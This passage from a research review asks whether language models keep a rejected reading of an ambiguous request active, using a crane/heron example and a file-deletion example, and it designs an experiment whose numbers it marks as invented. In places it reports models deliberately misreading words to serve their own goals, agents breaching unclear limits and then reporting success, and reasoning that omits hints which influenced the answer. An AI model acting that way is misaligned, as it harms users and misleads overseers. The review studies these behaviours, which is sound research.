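This gives about 5% for a word that was very unlikely and 45% for one that was almost certain.

For words that were likely to begin with, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in prompts where it worked and 0.19 where it failed. Part of this gap follows by definition, since a ban fails when the word remains probable. Rana also used activation patching to replace states in the late layers with states from a run without the ban. In prompts where the ban had worked, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38. This result suggests that the late layers contribute to the ban's effect, and it is better evidence of active suppression than a model not mentioning a topic.

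For unlikely words, the ban had almost no effect on average, because it lowered the probability by 0.02 in the 942 prompts where it worked and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where it failed. A bird-like name for a harbour machine is also fairly unlikely, so telling a model not to suggest one might occasionally make it more likely to do so. But this finding may not apply to naming a crane, which has many possible answers, whereas Rana's prompts have one obvious answer.

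*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that "do not mention X" makes X more likely in most of nine open models, an effect called rebound. The neutral prompts used for comparison leave out the whole instruction, so they don't mention X at all. The rebound could therefore come from X having just appeared in the prompt, whether or not the prompt forbids it.

### Ignoring a concept

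Gurnee and colleagues compared forbidding a concept with merely mentioning it. They had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence and used the J-lens to check whether a concept such as citrus fruits appeared in the models' internal states at the copied words. The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, and often appeared when the prompt told the models to concentrate on it. When the prompt described the concept as irrelevant to the task, it appeared much less often, but still more than when it wasn't mentioned.

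Telling the models to ignore a concept therefore made it appear more often than in the baseline. But mentioning the concept without any instruction made it appear almost as often as telling the models to concentrate on it. Compared with mentioning it alone, calling the concept irrelevant substantially reduced its presence, while telling the models "do not think about" it made little difference. So the models can partly set a concept aside, depending on how the instruction is worded.

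In a related test with 40 concepts, when the prompt told the model not to think about a concept, the lens also listed words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Before post-training, which includes instruction tuning, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but the words could also be a response to the instruction itself. The model copied the sentence perfectly in every trial, so the forbidden concept was present without changing the output.

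### Avoiding something may require representing it

A model asked for a country other than the one in a description has to identify the described country to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with 63 descriptions, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the described country or a different one. They then removed the J-lens direction for the described country, here "France", from some layers.

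Removing the "France" direction from layers 38 to 54, out of 100, hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to name another country, its probability of answering "France" rose about fivefold. Removing the direction for a different country by the same amount had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the result. In layers 75 to 92, removing the "France" direction made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

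The early representation of France therefore helped the model avoid France, while the late one helped produce it. This is causal evidence that a forbidden concept may be present in a model's states because the model is using it to comply, a possibility the probe experiments could not test.

The same could be true of a rejected reading. If the J-lens listed "bird" while a model was choosing names for the harbour crane, the "bird" representation might be making the name Heron more likely, or it might be helping the model avoid that name. Removing the "bird" direction and checking whether Heron became more or less likely would distinguish these possibilities. Ideally, the test would be repeated at several depths, because the effect of removing "France" reversed between the early and late layers.

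### Three ways to leave the April drafts alone

A corrected value and a forbidden topic both appear in the text, along with a statement that one is wrong or the other unwanted. A rejected reading may have neither. In "Delete the drafts and notes from March", no separate words express the grouping that covers every draft. If the assistant picks the more cautious grouping, the conversation may never mention the other. What the user writes next determines which kind of evidence is most relevant:

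| The user adds | Closest case |
|---|---|
| "I meant only the March drafts, not all of them." | A corrected value |
| "Don't delete the April drafts." | A forbidden topic |
| Nothing | A rejected reading that nobody has stated |

The first addition differs from Ding's corrections because the user never said to delete all the drafts. The assistant would have to connect "not all of them" with a grouping it may not have considered. If it had considered that grouping, the results on corrected values suggest that some influence could remain, although the influence reversed in the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The addition also mentions deleting all the drafts, which could introduce the idea to an assistant that had understood the request correctly.

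The second addition puts "delete" and "April drafts" in the same sentence. A banned word causes harm by appearing in the output, but an assistant can safely write "April drafts" in its summary as long as it leaves the files alone. The work on banned words is therefore a weak reason to write "Delete only files from March" instead. Naming the drafts may even help, because it gives the assistant something definite to check before it deletes anything, just as the model needed to represent France to avoid it.

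When the user adds nothing to the request, there is no mention of the broader grouping that could increase its influence, but nothing prompts the model to suppress it either. Any influence is also harder to study, because both readings come from the same words. Ding could block attention to the sentence about Thursday, but blocking attention to "drafts and notes from March" would remove both readings.

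Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than removing the text it corrects. For the user with files to delete, that would mean starting a new conversation with "Delete the March drafts and the March notes." This request has no ambiguous grouping, and it excludes the April drafts without mentioning them.

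## Do models notice ambiguous instructions and report what influenced them?

Somebody has to notice that "Delete the drafts and notes from March" is ambiguous before they can rewrite it to be clear. The user may not notice, because people who write an ambiguous sentence usually have only one meaning in mind. The assistant would then have to notice that the request has two readings and do something about it, such as ask which one the user meant.

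### A signal for unclear questions

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired questions that leave out a necessary detail, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", with versions that supply it, such as "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" They averaged the model's states over all the tokens in each question and trained a probe on these averages to tell the two kinds apart. The probes classified new questions with 91% to 97% accuracy.

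Of the thousands of numbers in each state, one carried most of this signal in Mistral, one in Gemma and three in Llama. Zhang and colleagues call these numbers neurons. To test whether they affect behaviour, the researchers took unclear questions that a model had answered directly and shifted the neurons towards their values for questions it had declined to answer. Llama then declined or asked for clarification about half of the time, Mistral 18% to 24% and Gemma 12% to 13%. The opposite shift turned 17% to 56% of refusals and requests for clarification into direct answers.

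The neurons may be detecting a question's length rather than its ambiguity. Adding a detail makes a question longer, and an average over tokens can depend on length. In many transformers, a few of the numbers in a state are very large at the first token, whatever the text is about, and small everywhere else. If such a number is 300 at the first token and close to zero afterwards, its average is about 30 for a question of ten tokens and 20 for one of fifteen. A probe could then separate the two kinds of question by their length. This would explain why so few neurons are enough and why the signal appears within the first five layers. Zhang and colleagues found that the probes rarely flag ordinary quiz questions as ambiguous, but quiz questions also tend to be long, so a probe that detects length could give the same result.

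Length doesn't explain the change in behaviour so easily. But the researchers found the direction of the shift by comparing unclear questions that the model had declined with clear ones, so the shift may represent declining to answer rather than ambiguity.

Even a perfect ambiguity detector would reveal little about a rejected reading. A model can detect that the question about the president lacks a country without representing Russia or any other specific country. An assistant could also miss the ambiguity in the deletion request even though the grouping that covers every draft is active in it.

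### Getting a model to list the readings

If a model writes down a particular reading, it can clearly form that reading. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to respond to a request with a list of interpretations and an answer for each. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For database requests, the reward was

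$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{m}{|A|}, \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{m}{|P|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of correct answers, $|P|$ is the number of answers the model gives, and $m$ is how many of the correct answers it finds. If an ambiguous request has two correct answers, finding one earns 0.5, and finding both earns 1 even if the model adds a wrong third answer. For a clear request, one correct answer and one superfluous answer earn only 0.5. The model therefore has a reason to list every reading of an ambiguous request but not to invent readings of a clear one.

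After training, the model found every reading for 74% of the ambiguous database requests, some of which have the same structure as the deletion request. With instructions alone, the same model did this for 4%, and a version with 235 billion parameters for 18%. Before training, the small model also wrote the right query for only 22% of the clear requests, so part of its failure had nothing to do with ambiguity. In conversations about a text, which required no code, training raised the share only from 46% to 61%. The model also continued to treat clear questions there as ambiguous, and only 41% of its answers to them were right, the same as before training.

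Saparina and Lapata also sampled many separate answers from a model, but this did not recover the missing readings. So an assistant might delete only the March files in all of a hundred runs and still be able to form the other grouping. But a list produced on request doesn't show that both groupings were active when the assistant was just carrying out the task. The model may have constructed the alternatives because it was told to look for them.

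Some evidence suggests that models can work out both readings without such an instruction. Saparina and Lapata mention a study by Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin in which models deliberately misread a word like "some", or the bracketing of a logical statement, to pursue their own goals over the user's. A model could hardly exploit such a loophole without representing both the user's intended reading and the one that serves its goals better.

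### Asking, assuming and guessing

Models that can recognise ambiguity often don't mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

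The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would catch about 70% of the ambiguous ones without recognising any ambiguity. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous also hints that it might be.

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. If a picture shows several men, "What is the man holding?" has several readings. Three models with about 8 billion parameters each almost never asked which person or object a question was about. But a classifier that read the internal states of one of them, Qwen3-VL, distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 77% accuracy on one dataset and 94% on another. So the states contained information about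 the ambiguity that the model didn't use to ask for clarification, although on the first dataset the classifier may have responded to vague wording.

The researchers then tried to make the models ask for clarification by steering them, which means adding a fixed vector to their states. Qwen3-VL asked on 3% of the ambiguous questions in the first dataset with steering alone, 44% with only an instruction to ask when something was unclear, and 92% with both. But the combination also made the three models ask or list alternatives for 66% of the clear questions. When the researchers used the classifier to choose whether to steer a model towards or away from asking, that figure fell to 17%, and the share of all questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

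For agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the harness (the software that manages the model's context and access to tools) also matters. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on instructions for managing computer systems. Codex-5.1-mini asked for clarification 32% of the time in one harness and 11% in another, possibly because the first gave it an explicit tool for asking. So an agent's failure to ask is weak evidence that the model missed the ambiguity. Agents also asked more often when the target of a command was unclear, but not when its purpose was vaguer or a mistake could do more damage. This is fairly encouraging for the deletion request, where the doubt is about which files to delete.

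Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give more reason to worry about it in *AM-Bench*. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the limits on what the agent could do were ambiguous or missing. An unclear goal often stopped agents from finishing. With unclear limits, they finished almost as often as usual, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73 percentage points. An assistant that made the same kind of mistake with the deletion request would delete the April drafts and report that it had finished.

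That 73-point drop combines ambiguous limits with limits that the instructions never mentioned, and an agent can't be expected to follow a rule nobody gave it. Ambiguous limits caused less trouble than missing ones. Huang and colleagues also estimated that if every agent that asked for clarification had received complete information, agents would have finished more tasks but still committed most of the violations. This suggests that agents mostly asked when they were stuck, not when they were about to overstep a limit.

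An agent can also state how it interpreted a request and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4, wrote reports on questions with missing details. Most often, they gave no sign of noticing the gaps. When they did acknowledge one, they usually stated an assumption rather than asking. Wen and colleagues call the silent responses "unaware", but they judged this from the agents' written reasoning and answers, and an agent may notice a gap without writing about it. Stating an assumption didn't improve the reports. In three of four comparisons, quality fell further when agents stated an assumption than when they said nothing, perhaps because they mentioned only the most serious gaps.

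Models can learn to ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to do this, which asked about 86% of vague instructions. Its choice of whether to ask was right for 84% of all instructions, including the clear ones.

### Hints that models don't mention

No published experiment seems to have tested whether models disclose the influence of a rejected reading. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

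Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions followed by a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is (D) but I'm curious to hear what you think." They counted a hint as influential if it raised the probability of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points, and trained a probe to detect this influence from the model's internal states. A second model judged whether the reasoning showed any awareness of the hint.

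When the probe detected an influence, Llama-3.1-8B acknowledged the hint in 29% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 23%. The published rates also make it possible to calculate how much a mention, or its absence, reveals. This is how often the probe detected an influence:

| Model and text | All answers | Hint mentioned | Hint not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short reasoning | 38% | 70% | 32% |
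| Gemma-2-9B, short reasoning | 39% | 82% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning | 14% | 29% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning and answer | 8% | 10% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer after long reasoning | 7% | 11% | 6% |

When the reasoning is short, leaving out the hint is very weak evidence that the hint had no influence. For a given answer from Llama, the chance that the hint influenced it is 38% before reading the reasoning and 32% after finding no mention of the hint there.

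When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, it rarely left out a hint that influenced it, so the lack of any mention became much better evidence that the hint had no influence. It discussed the hint in about two thirds of cases, and the probe found no influence in 90% of those. Whether the final answer mentioned the hint, which is all that many users would see, was again almost uninformative about its influence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which also reasons at length, was in between. The probe detected an influence in 14% of its answers overall and in 8% of those where neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

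These percentages depend on a probe that was between 83% and 91% accurate on new examples across the study's three tasks. Where true influences are rare, even a few errors can distort the result. The second model also judged acknowledgements leniently, counting statements such as "Your initial thought of (D) is incorrect". That is reasonable for measuring awareness, but a model that rejects a hint is not admitting to having followed it.

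Hong and colleagues also rewarded models for reasoning that matched the probe's verdict. On the hint questions, this mostly taught Qwen3-8B to stop mentioning hints that hadn't affected its answer. Removing the hint changed the models' answers about as often after training as before, so the training seems to have changed their reports but not how they reached their answers. The same method might improve reports about rejected readings, but it would first need a reliable probe for those readings.

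### Do models know which words influence them?

A model may leave an influence out of its reasoning because it can't detect the influence. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* by deleting single words. They used two Qwen-3.5 models and two Gemma-3 models.

In the first test, researchers deleted one word from the reasoning a model had written so far and checked whether its most likely next word changed. If it did, they showed the model the original text and asked whether deleting that word would change the next word. The Qwen models wrongly said no for 31% to 80% of the deleted words that had changed the next word, depending on the model and the type of question, and the Gemma models for 11% to 46%. The larger model in each family was usually no better than the smaller one.

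Many of these influences are small. In one example that few people would predict, deleting an earlier "and" changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant". The probability of "complete" fell from 14.4% to 8.5%, below that of "significant", which had started at 12.1%.

The second test deleted words from the prompt and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's whole response. When the change was at least 0.1 nats per token, the models denied that the response depended on the word in 9% to 68% of cases. Some of these denials may have been correct, because the models were asked whether deleting the word would change the response's claims or numbers, while the measurement also picked up changes in wording. The instructions also told the models that common function words are almost always filler, which encouraged them to say no.

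The models' verdicts agreed well with those of people and of two other models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1, though none of them had access to the first model's states. When asked which words influenced it, a model apparently judges which words ought to matter, much as an outsider would, without using any record of which words did.

Some of the influences that models denied made their answers less accurate. Jiang and colleagues took the most influential prompt word that a model had called irrelevant, blocked its direct contribution to later processing, and let the model answer again. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 72% to 81% for the smallest model. Averaged over five sets of questions, it rose by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Blocking the most influential word whether or not the model had called it irrelevant sharply reduced accuracy on the maths problems,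 since that word was often a number the model needed. The models' judgements are therefore useful for deciding which words should influence an answer, even though they are an unreliable guide to which words actually influence it.

### If the reasoning never mentions a bird

Suppose an assistant is asked to name the harbour crane, reasons only about strength, height and the sea, and then suggests Heron. If someone already thought there was a 50% chance that the bird reading had influenced its suggestions, the results would lower that estimate to about 44% for short reasoning and about 16% for long reasoning like Qwen3-8B's.

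Both figures are probably too low for a rejected reading. The hint was a separate sentence that recommended an answer, so a model could easily mention it. The bird reading comes from the same word as the machine reading, and no part of the request recommends it. Asking the assistant directly whether the word "crane" made a difference might not help, because it may answer as an outsider would and say that the request was clearly about a machine.

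Suppose the reasoning does include "A crane is also a bird, but this one is a machine." That shows that the assistant formed the bird reading, but not that the reading affected the names. The assistant may have mentioned the bird to avoid it, just as a model apparently uses its representation of France to name a different country. The sentence also puts the word "bird" into the text that the assistant draws on when it writes the list, so if the list includes Heron, the cause could be the rejected reading or just that word.

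## How could an experiment detect a rejected reading at work?

One list that includes Heron is weak evidence, because the name could come from the bird reading, from the look of the machine or from chance. An experimenter would have to compare many lists from requests that differ only in whether the bird reading was available and when the context ruled it out. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for ambiguous instructions, so every result given for it here is invented.

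### Four versions of the crane request

The experiment varies the word and the position of the sentence that clarifies it. A filler sentence keeps "crane" in the same place in both orders:

- **Context last:** "Our deadline is Friday. Suggest ten names for our new crane. We make harbour machinery."
- **Context first:** "We make harbour machinery. Suggest ten names for our new crane. Our deadline is Friday."

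The other two versions have "hoist" instead of "crane". Each request starts a new conversation, and judges who don't know which version produced a name decide whether it suggests a bird. They should ignore names that contain the word "crane", because Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, found that mentioning a word in a prompt made a model more likely to use it later, and the "hoist" requests never mention a crane.

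Suppose these are the shares of bird-like names:

| Invented results | "Crane" | "Hoist" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context last | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Context first | 7% | 3% | 4 points |

The double difference is

$$D = (12 - 3) - (7 - 3) = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is the part of the effect of "crane" that depends on the clarification coming too late to affect the model's states at that word. Ding similarly used four sentences to isolate the effect of an abandoned structure.

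With 1,000 independent names for each version, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88 + 0.07 \times 0.93 + 2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. A real effect could easily be smaller. To shrink the margin from 3 points to 0.6, the experimenter would need 25,000 names for each version.

A negative double difference would also matter, because it would mean that "crane" led to fewer bird-like names when the clarification came late, as if the model had suppressed the bird reading.

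The experimenter should also calculate the result in log-odds, because percentage points can be misleading when the rates for "hoist" differ between the two orders. Suppose that putting the context last doubles the odds of a bird-like name for both words. The rate for "hoist" would rise from 3% to 5.8% and the rate for "crane" from 7% to 13.1%. The double difference would be 3.3 percentage points, even though the order affected both words alike. In log-odds, it would be zero. In the main example, the rate for "hoist" is 3% in both orders, and the double difference is about 0.6 nats.

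### What the comparisons remove

Comparing "crane" with "hoist" controls for bird names that any harbour machine might attract, such as Cormorant. It doesn't control for deliberate puns or for associations with the selected meaning. A crane with a long arm over the water looks a bit like a heron, for example, and a hoist may not have an arm.

Comparing the two orders for "crane" controls for much of this, because the machine looks the same and the pun is available whichever sentence comes first. But the order might affect the list, for example because the model has just processed a sentence about a deadline rather than one about machinery. The "hoist" requests measure that effect without the ambiguous word, and the double difference subtracts it.

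Effects that depend on the combination of word and order remain. "Harbour" suggests water, which may prime a model for wading birds more strongly after "crane" than after "hoist", especially if the harbour comes up just before the list. The experimenter could check this by using several clarifying sentences, including some about building sites. A request that reveals only at the end that the crane is a machine may also look more like the set-up for a joke.

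A separate test could make puns less likely. The user writes, "Reply OK when you have read this. Our new crane arrives on Monday. We make harbour machinery." After the model replies, the user asks it to name any animal. There is little reason to joke about cranes at that point, so an excess of birds would be harder to explain as wordplay. The excess could still come from word association, so the experiment also needs a version in which the machine is a hoist and the company's address is 12 Crane Street.

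The double difference may also understate the effect of the rejected reading. Some of the 4-point difference when the context comes first could come from a bird reading that forms despite the context, as exhaustive access predicts, and the subtraction removes that part as if it were background.

### Why a thousand names may not be enough

A list of ten names does not provide ten independent observations. Once a model has suggested Heron, it may go on to Egret and Stork because it has settled on a theme. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

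$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of names per reply and $\rho$ is the correlation between names from the same reply. If the correlation is 0.3, the design effect for lists of ten is 3.7, so 1,000 names from 100 replies give about as much information as 270 independent names. The 95% interval then widens to about −1 to 11 points and now includes zero.

This is a common problem in tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times as large when the calculation took the grouping into account. For the crane experiment, the simplest solution is to count only the first name in each reply, which also keeps the count from being affected when one bird-like name leads to another.

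With an open model, the experimenter can avoid sampling noise by directly calculating the probability of each name on a fixed list. Miller recommends using probabilities when the model answers without reasoning first, but advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

Even a million replies about cranes would mostly provide information about the word "crane". Its two meanings are related, its machine meaning has a particular shape, and either could produce an unusual result. To draw conclusions about ambiguous words in general, the experimenter has to treat each word as one observation. If the true effect varies between words with a standard deviation $s_w$, and the estimate for each word has a standard error $s_e$, the standard error of the average over $N$ words is

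$$\sqrt{\frac{s_w^2 + s_e^2}{N}}$$

If $s_w$ is 6 points, the margin of error is 1.7 points with 50 words and 1,000 independent names per version of each request. With 100 names per version, it is 2.1 points. Adding words therefore reduces the margin much more than adding replies does.

*GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that ordinary confidence intervals can fail with grouped questions. Reusing the same words doesn't solve the problem. Goworek and Dubossarsky made 870 ordered pairs from 30 words, but note that the pairs are not fully independent.

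Suitable words include "seal" (an animal or a plumbing part) and "pitcher" (a jug or a baseball player), each with its own unambiguous substitute, such as "gasket" or "jug". The dominant meaning should be the wrong one in half of the requests, because human research suggests the effect will be largest in those cases. The experimenter should start with far more words than the final test needs. Scott and colleagues collected 190 candidate sentence pairs for words with unrelated meanings, but only 66 to 86 per model met the requirements for activation patching, such as matching token positions.

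### Did the model select the machine?

The experiment tests a rejected reading only if the model took the crane to be a machine, and clarifying sentences don't always have the expected effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". In sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", the model gave the redefined word an average probability of 59%. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse, with no reference to the instruction, reversed the model's preference.

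A few misreadings could produce much of the effect in this invented example. Suppose that with the context last, the model takes the crane to be a bird in 3% of replies, and 90% of the names in those replies are bird-like. The overall rate would then be 12% if only 9.6% of the names in the remaining replies were bird-like. The double difference for replies that selected the machine would be 2.6 points rather than 5.

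The judges can't fix this by discarding lists that seem to be about a bird, because that would discard the names they are supposed to count. Instead, the experimenter can run a separate batch in which the model adds a short description of the product, such as "lifts containers off ships". The experimenter then drops any word for which more than, say, 1 in 200 descriptions are wrong, and keeps every reply in the main experiment. The main experiment doesn't ask for descriptions, because having to describe the machine first might alter the names.

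### Building a probe for the bird

If the names differ, the next step is to use a probe to look for the bird reading inside the model. A probe could also help if the names don't differ, since the reading may be present without having a visible effect. The experimenter would train the probe on sentences with unambiguous words, such as "The stork landed on the roof" and "The forklift stopped at the gate", and then apply it to the crane request.

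Training the probe on "crane" would make the task too easy, because the probe could learn that words like "waded" and "steel" tend to come before it. The probe should also be tested on new words before it is used on "crane". If a probe trained on "stork" and "forklift" can't classify "pelican" and "bulldozer", its score for "crane" means little. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, tested a simple probe, a single linear layer, on new words to guard against memorisation.

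When the clarifying context comes after "crane", a high bird score at "crane" shows only that the bird reading was still possible at that point. At "machinery" or the final token before the reply, the context has ruled out the bird reading, so a high score there would be more informative.

Trying every layer and position and reporting the best result would make chance findings likely. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, suggest choosing positions with the J-lens. They had models navigate a grid and added up the probabilities the lens gave to direction words at each position. In GPT-OSS-20B, one linear probe identified the model's current choice of move with 80% accuracy at the positions where this sum was highest, compared with 61% at random positions and 25% by chance. For the crane experiment, the experimenter could choose positions by adding up the probabilities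 of words such as "bird", "wings" and "feathers", using different requests from those in the final test.

At the same layer, the lens alone identified the move with only 27% accuracy. A probe could therefore find a bird reading easily even if the lens doesn't list "bird". Measuring the distance between states can't replace either method, because late-layer distances can shrink whether or not the rejected meaning is still there.

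### When a probe only recognises the word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for probes that memorise. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by learning which label belongs to which word. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity. They tried this with ELMo, an older language model, and probes that identified parts of speech:

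| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good until the control task shows how much the neural network can memorise. The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell what the probe has picked up. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that control tasks suit properties of individual words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Control tasks would therefore be harder to use for the two groupings in the deletion request.

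For the crane probe, the experimenter would give "stork", "forklift" and every other training word a random label and train another probe of the same kind. But even a highly selective probe may respond to the word "crane" itself rather than to the bird reading. In ordinary text, "crane" appears near both birds and machines, so its embedding probably resembles those of "stork" and "forklift". A probe could detect this resemblance in any sentence that contains the word.

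The same problem arises at later positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in standard transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The final state of the "crane" request therefore differs from that of the "hoist" request even if the bird reading never formed. They also wrote a program that reconstructs the exact text from a model's states at one layer. A sufficiently flexible probe could likewise recover the word "crane" and map it to both of its meanings, as a dictionary does.

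Probes can give misleading evidence of a rejected reading. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests like those they were trained on, but they also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, so the word "kill" may have been enough to trigger them, even if the model was not representing the rejected reading, in which a snake is killed.

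The experimenter can also apply the double difference to the probe's scores. Both orders contain "crane" in the same position, so its presence alone should raise the bird score about equally in both. If the score at the final token is higher with the context last, and there is no such difference with "hoist", the probe is detecting more than the word's presence. This comparison could still miss a bird reading that is equally strong in both orders.

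### Spanish in the lens, Spanish on the page

Even if the bird is clearly present in the model's states, the model may not use it to choose names. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this gap between presence and use in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with eight short passages that never named the language they were written in. They gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether the language changed partway through.

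For a Spanish passage, the J-lens listed "Spanish" in all four tasks. The researchers then exchanged "Spanish" and "French" in the model's states at the question. If $V$ contains the lens directions for the two words and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the new state is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The two numbers in $c$ measure how much of each direction the state contains, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The rest of the state stays the same.

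After the swap, the model reported that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout during every task, but the model relied on that representation only for some of them.

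The swap changed two directions at the question's tokens, so the model could still have used information about the language from other parts of the states, or from the passage itself, when it continued in Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at the right length even though the lens showed no numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging forties for sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same exchange didn't change where the model broke the lines.

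In the crane experiment, the model might use "bird" to answer a question about other meanings of "crane" but not to choose names. It isn't obvious whether suggesting names is more like choosing a Spanish author or continuing a Spanish text, so the experimenter has to measure the effect of "bird" on the names.

### Replacing the states at "crane"

The most direct causal test replaces the states that the model computed at "crane" before it knew about the machinery. It needs an open model and two opening sentences with the same number of tokens, so that "crane" is in the same position in both orders. The steps are:

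1. Run the request with the context first and save the states at "crane" from every layer.
2. Run the request with the context last, but put the saved states in place of the original ones at "crane".
3. Let the model compute the rest of the request and write the list.
4. Do the same with "hoist", and compare the rates of bird-like names with those from the unaltered requests.

If the rate for "crane" falls from 12% to 7% and the rate for "hoist" stays at 3%, the double difference falls from 5 points to zero, so the states at "crane" accounted for all of it. If the rate for "crane" falls only to 8%, 1 point remains, so those states accounted for 80% of the double difference.

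Two other replacements would test the method. States from a request that begins with a different neutral sentence, such as "Our budget is small", should leave the rate near 12%, since the bird is still possible there. States from one that begins "We run a bird sanctuary" should raise it. If the sanctuary states don't change the names, the model is probably not using the states at "crane" much, or the experiment can't detect the effect.

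A simpler but less specific test is to block every later position from attending to "crane" and check whether bird-like names become rarer. This removes the machine reading along with the bird reading, and may leave the model without information about what it is supposed to name. Blocking can therefore show that the names depend on information from "crane", but only the replacement can show that they depend on which reading the states contain.

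Blocking can still show which route the effect takes. If the experimenter blocks only the reply's access to "crane" and the effect persists, later words such as "machinery" must be passing it on. If the effect then disappears when the experimenter also blocks those words' access to "crane", that confirms the indirect route. Ding found that different models used different routes for corrected facts, so the experimenter should test both.

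An altered model can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models. These pathways did nothing on the normal test prompts but could become active when researchers altered the models' states. Some interventions then succeeded only because of the added pathways. Measuring how far an altered state was from natural ones did not reliably identify these false successes.

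The risk was greatest when a program searched for the most effective change. In one task, for the three kinds of added pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successes it found came mostly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successes relied on individual units behaving abnormally. For the crane test, these results favour using whole states from real requests over searching for a "bird direction". Some risk remains, because the new states at "crane" appear beside words from another request.

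The same design could work for the deletion request. The clarifying sentence would be "Only touch files from March", placed before or after "Delete the drafts and notes from March." The unambiguous control would be "Delete the drafts from March and the notes from March." After the deletion, the user could ask which remaining files are no longer needed, and the experimenter would count how often the assistant lists the April drafts. For the causal test, the experimenter would replace the states at "from March", where the grouping first becomes possible, and perhaps at the words that follow.

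### Without access to the model's states

With commercial models, outsiders can usually run only the behavioural part of the experiment. They can still vary the word and the order, use many ambiguous words, add the Crane Street control and check which reading the model selected. They should send the requests in random order so that a model update during the experiment doesn't affect one version more than the others. If the provider reveals token probabilities, outsiders can use these to reduce noise.

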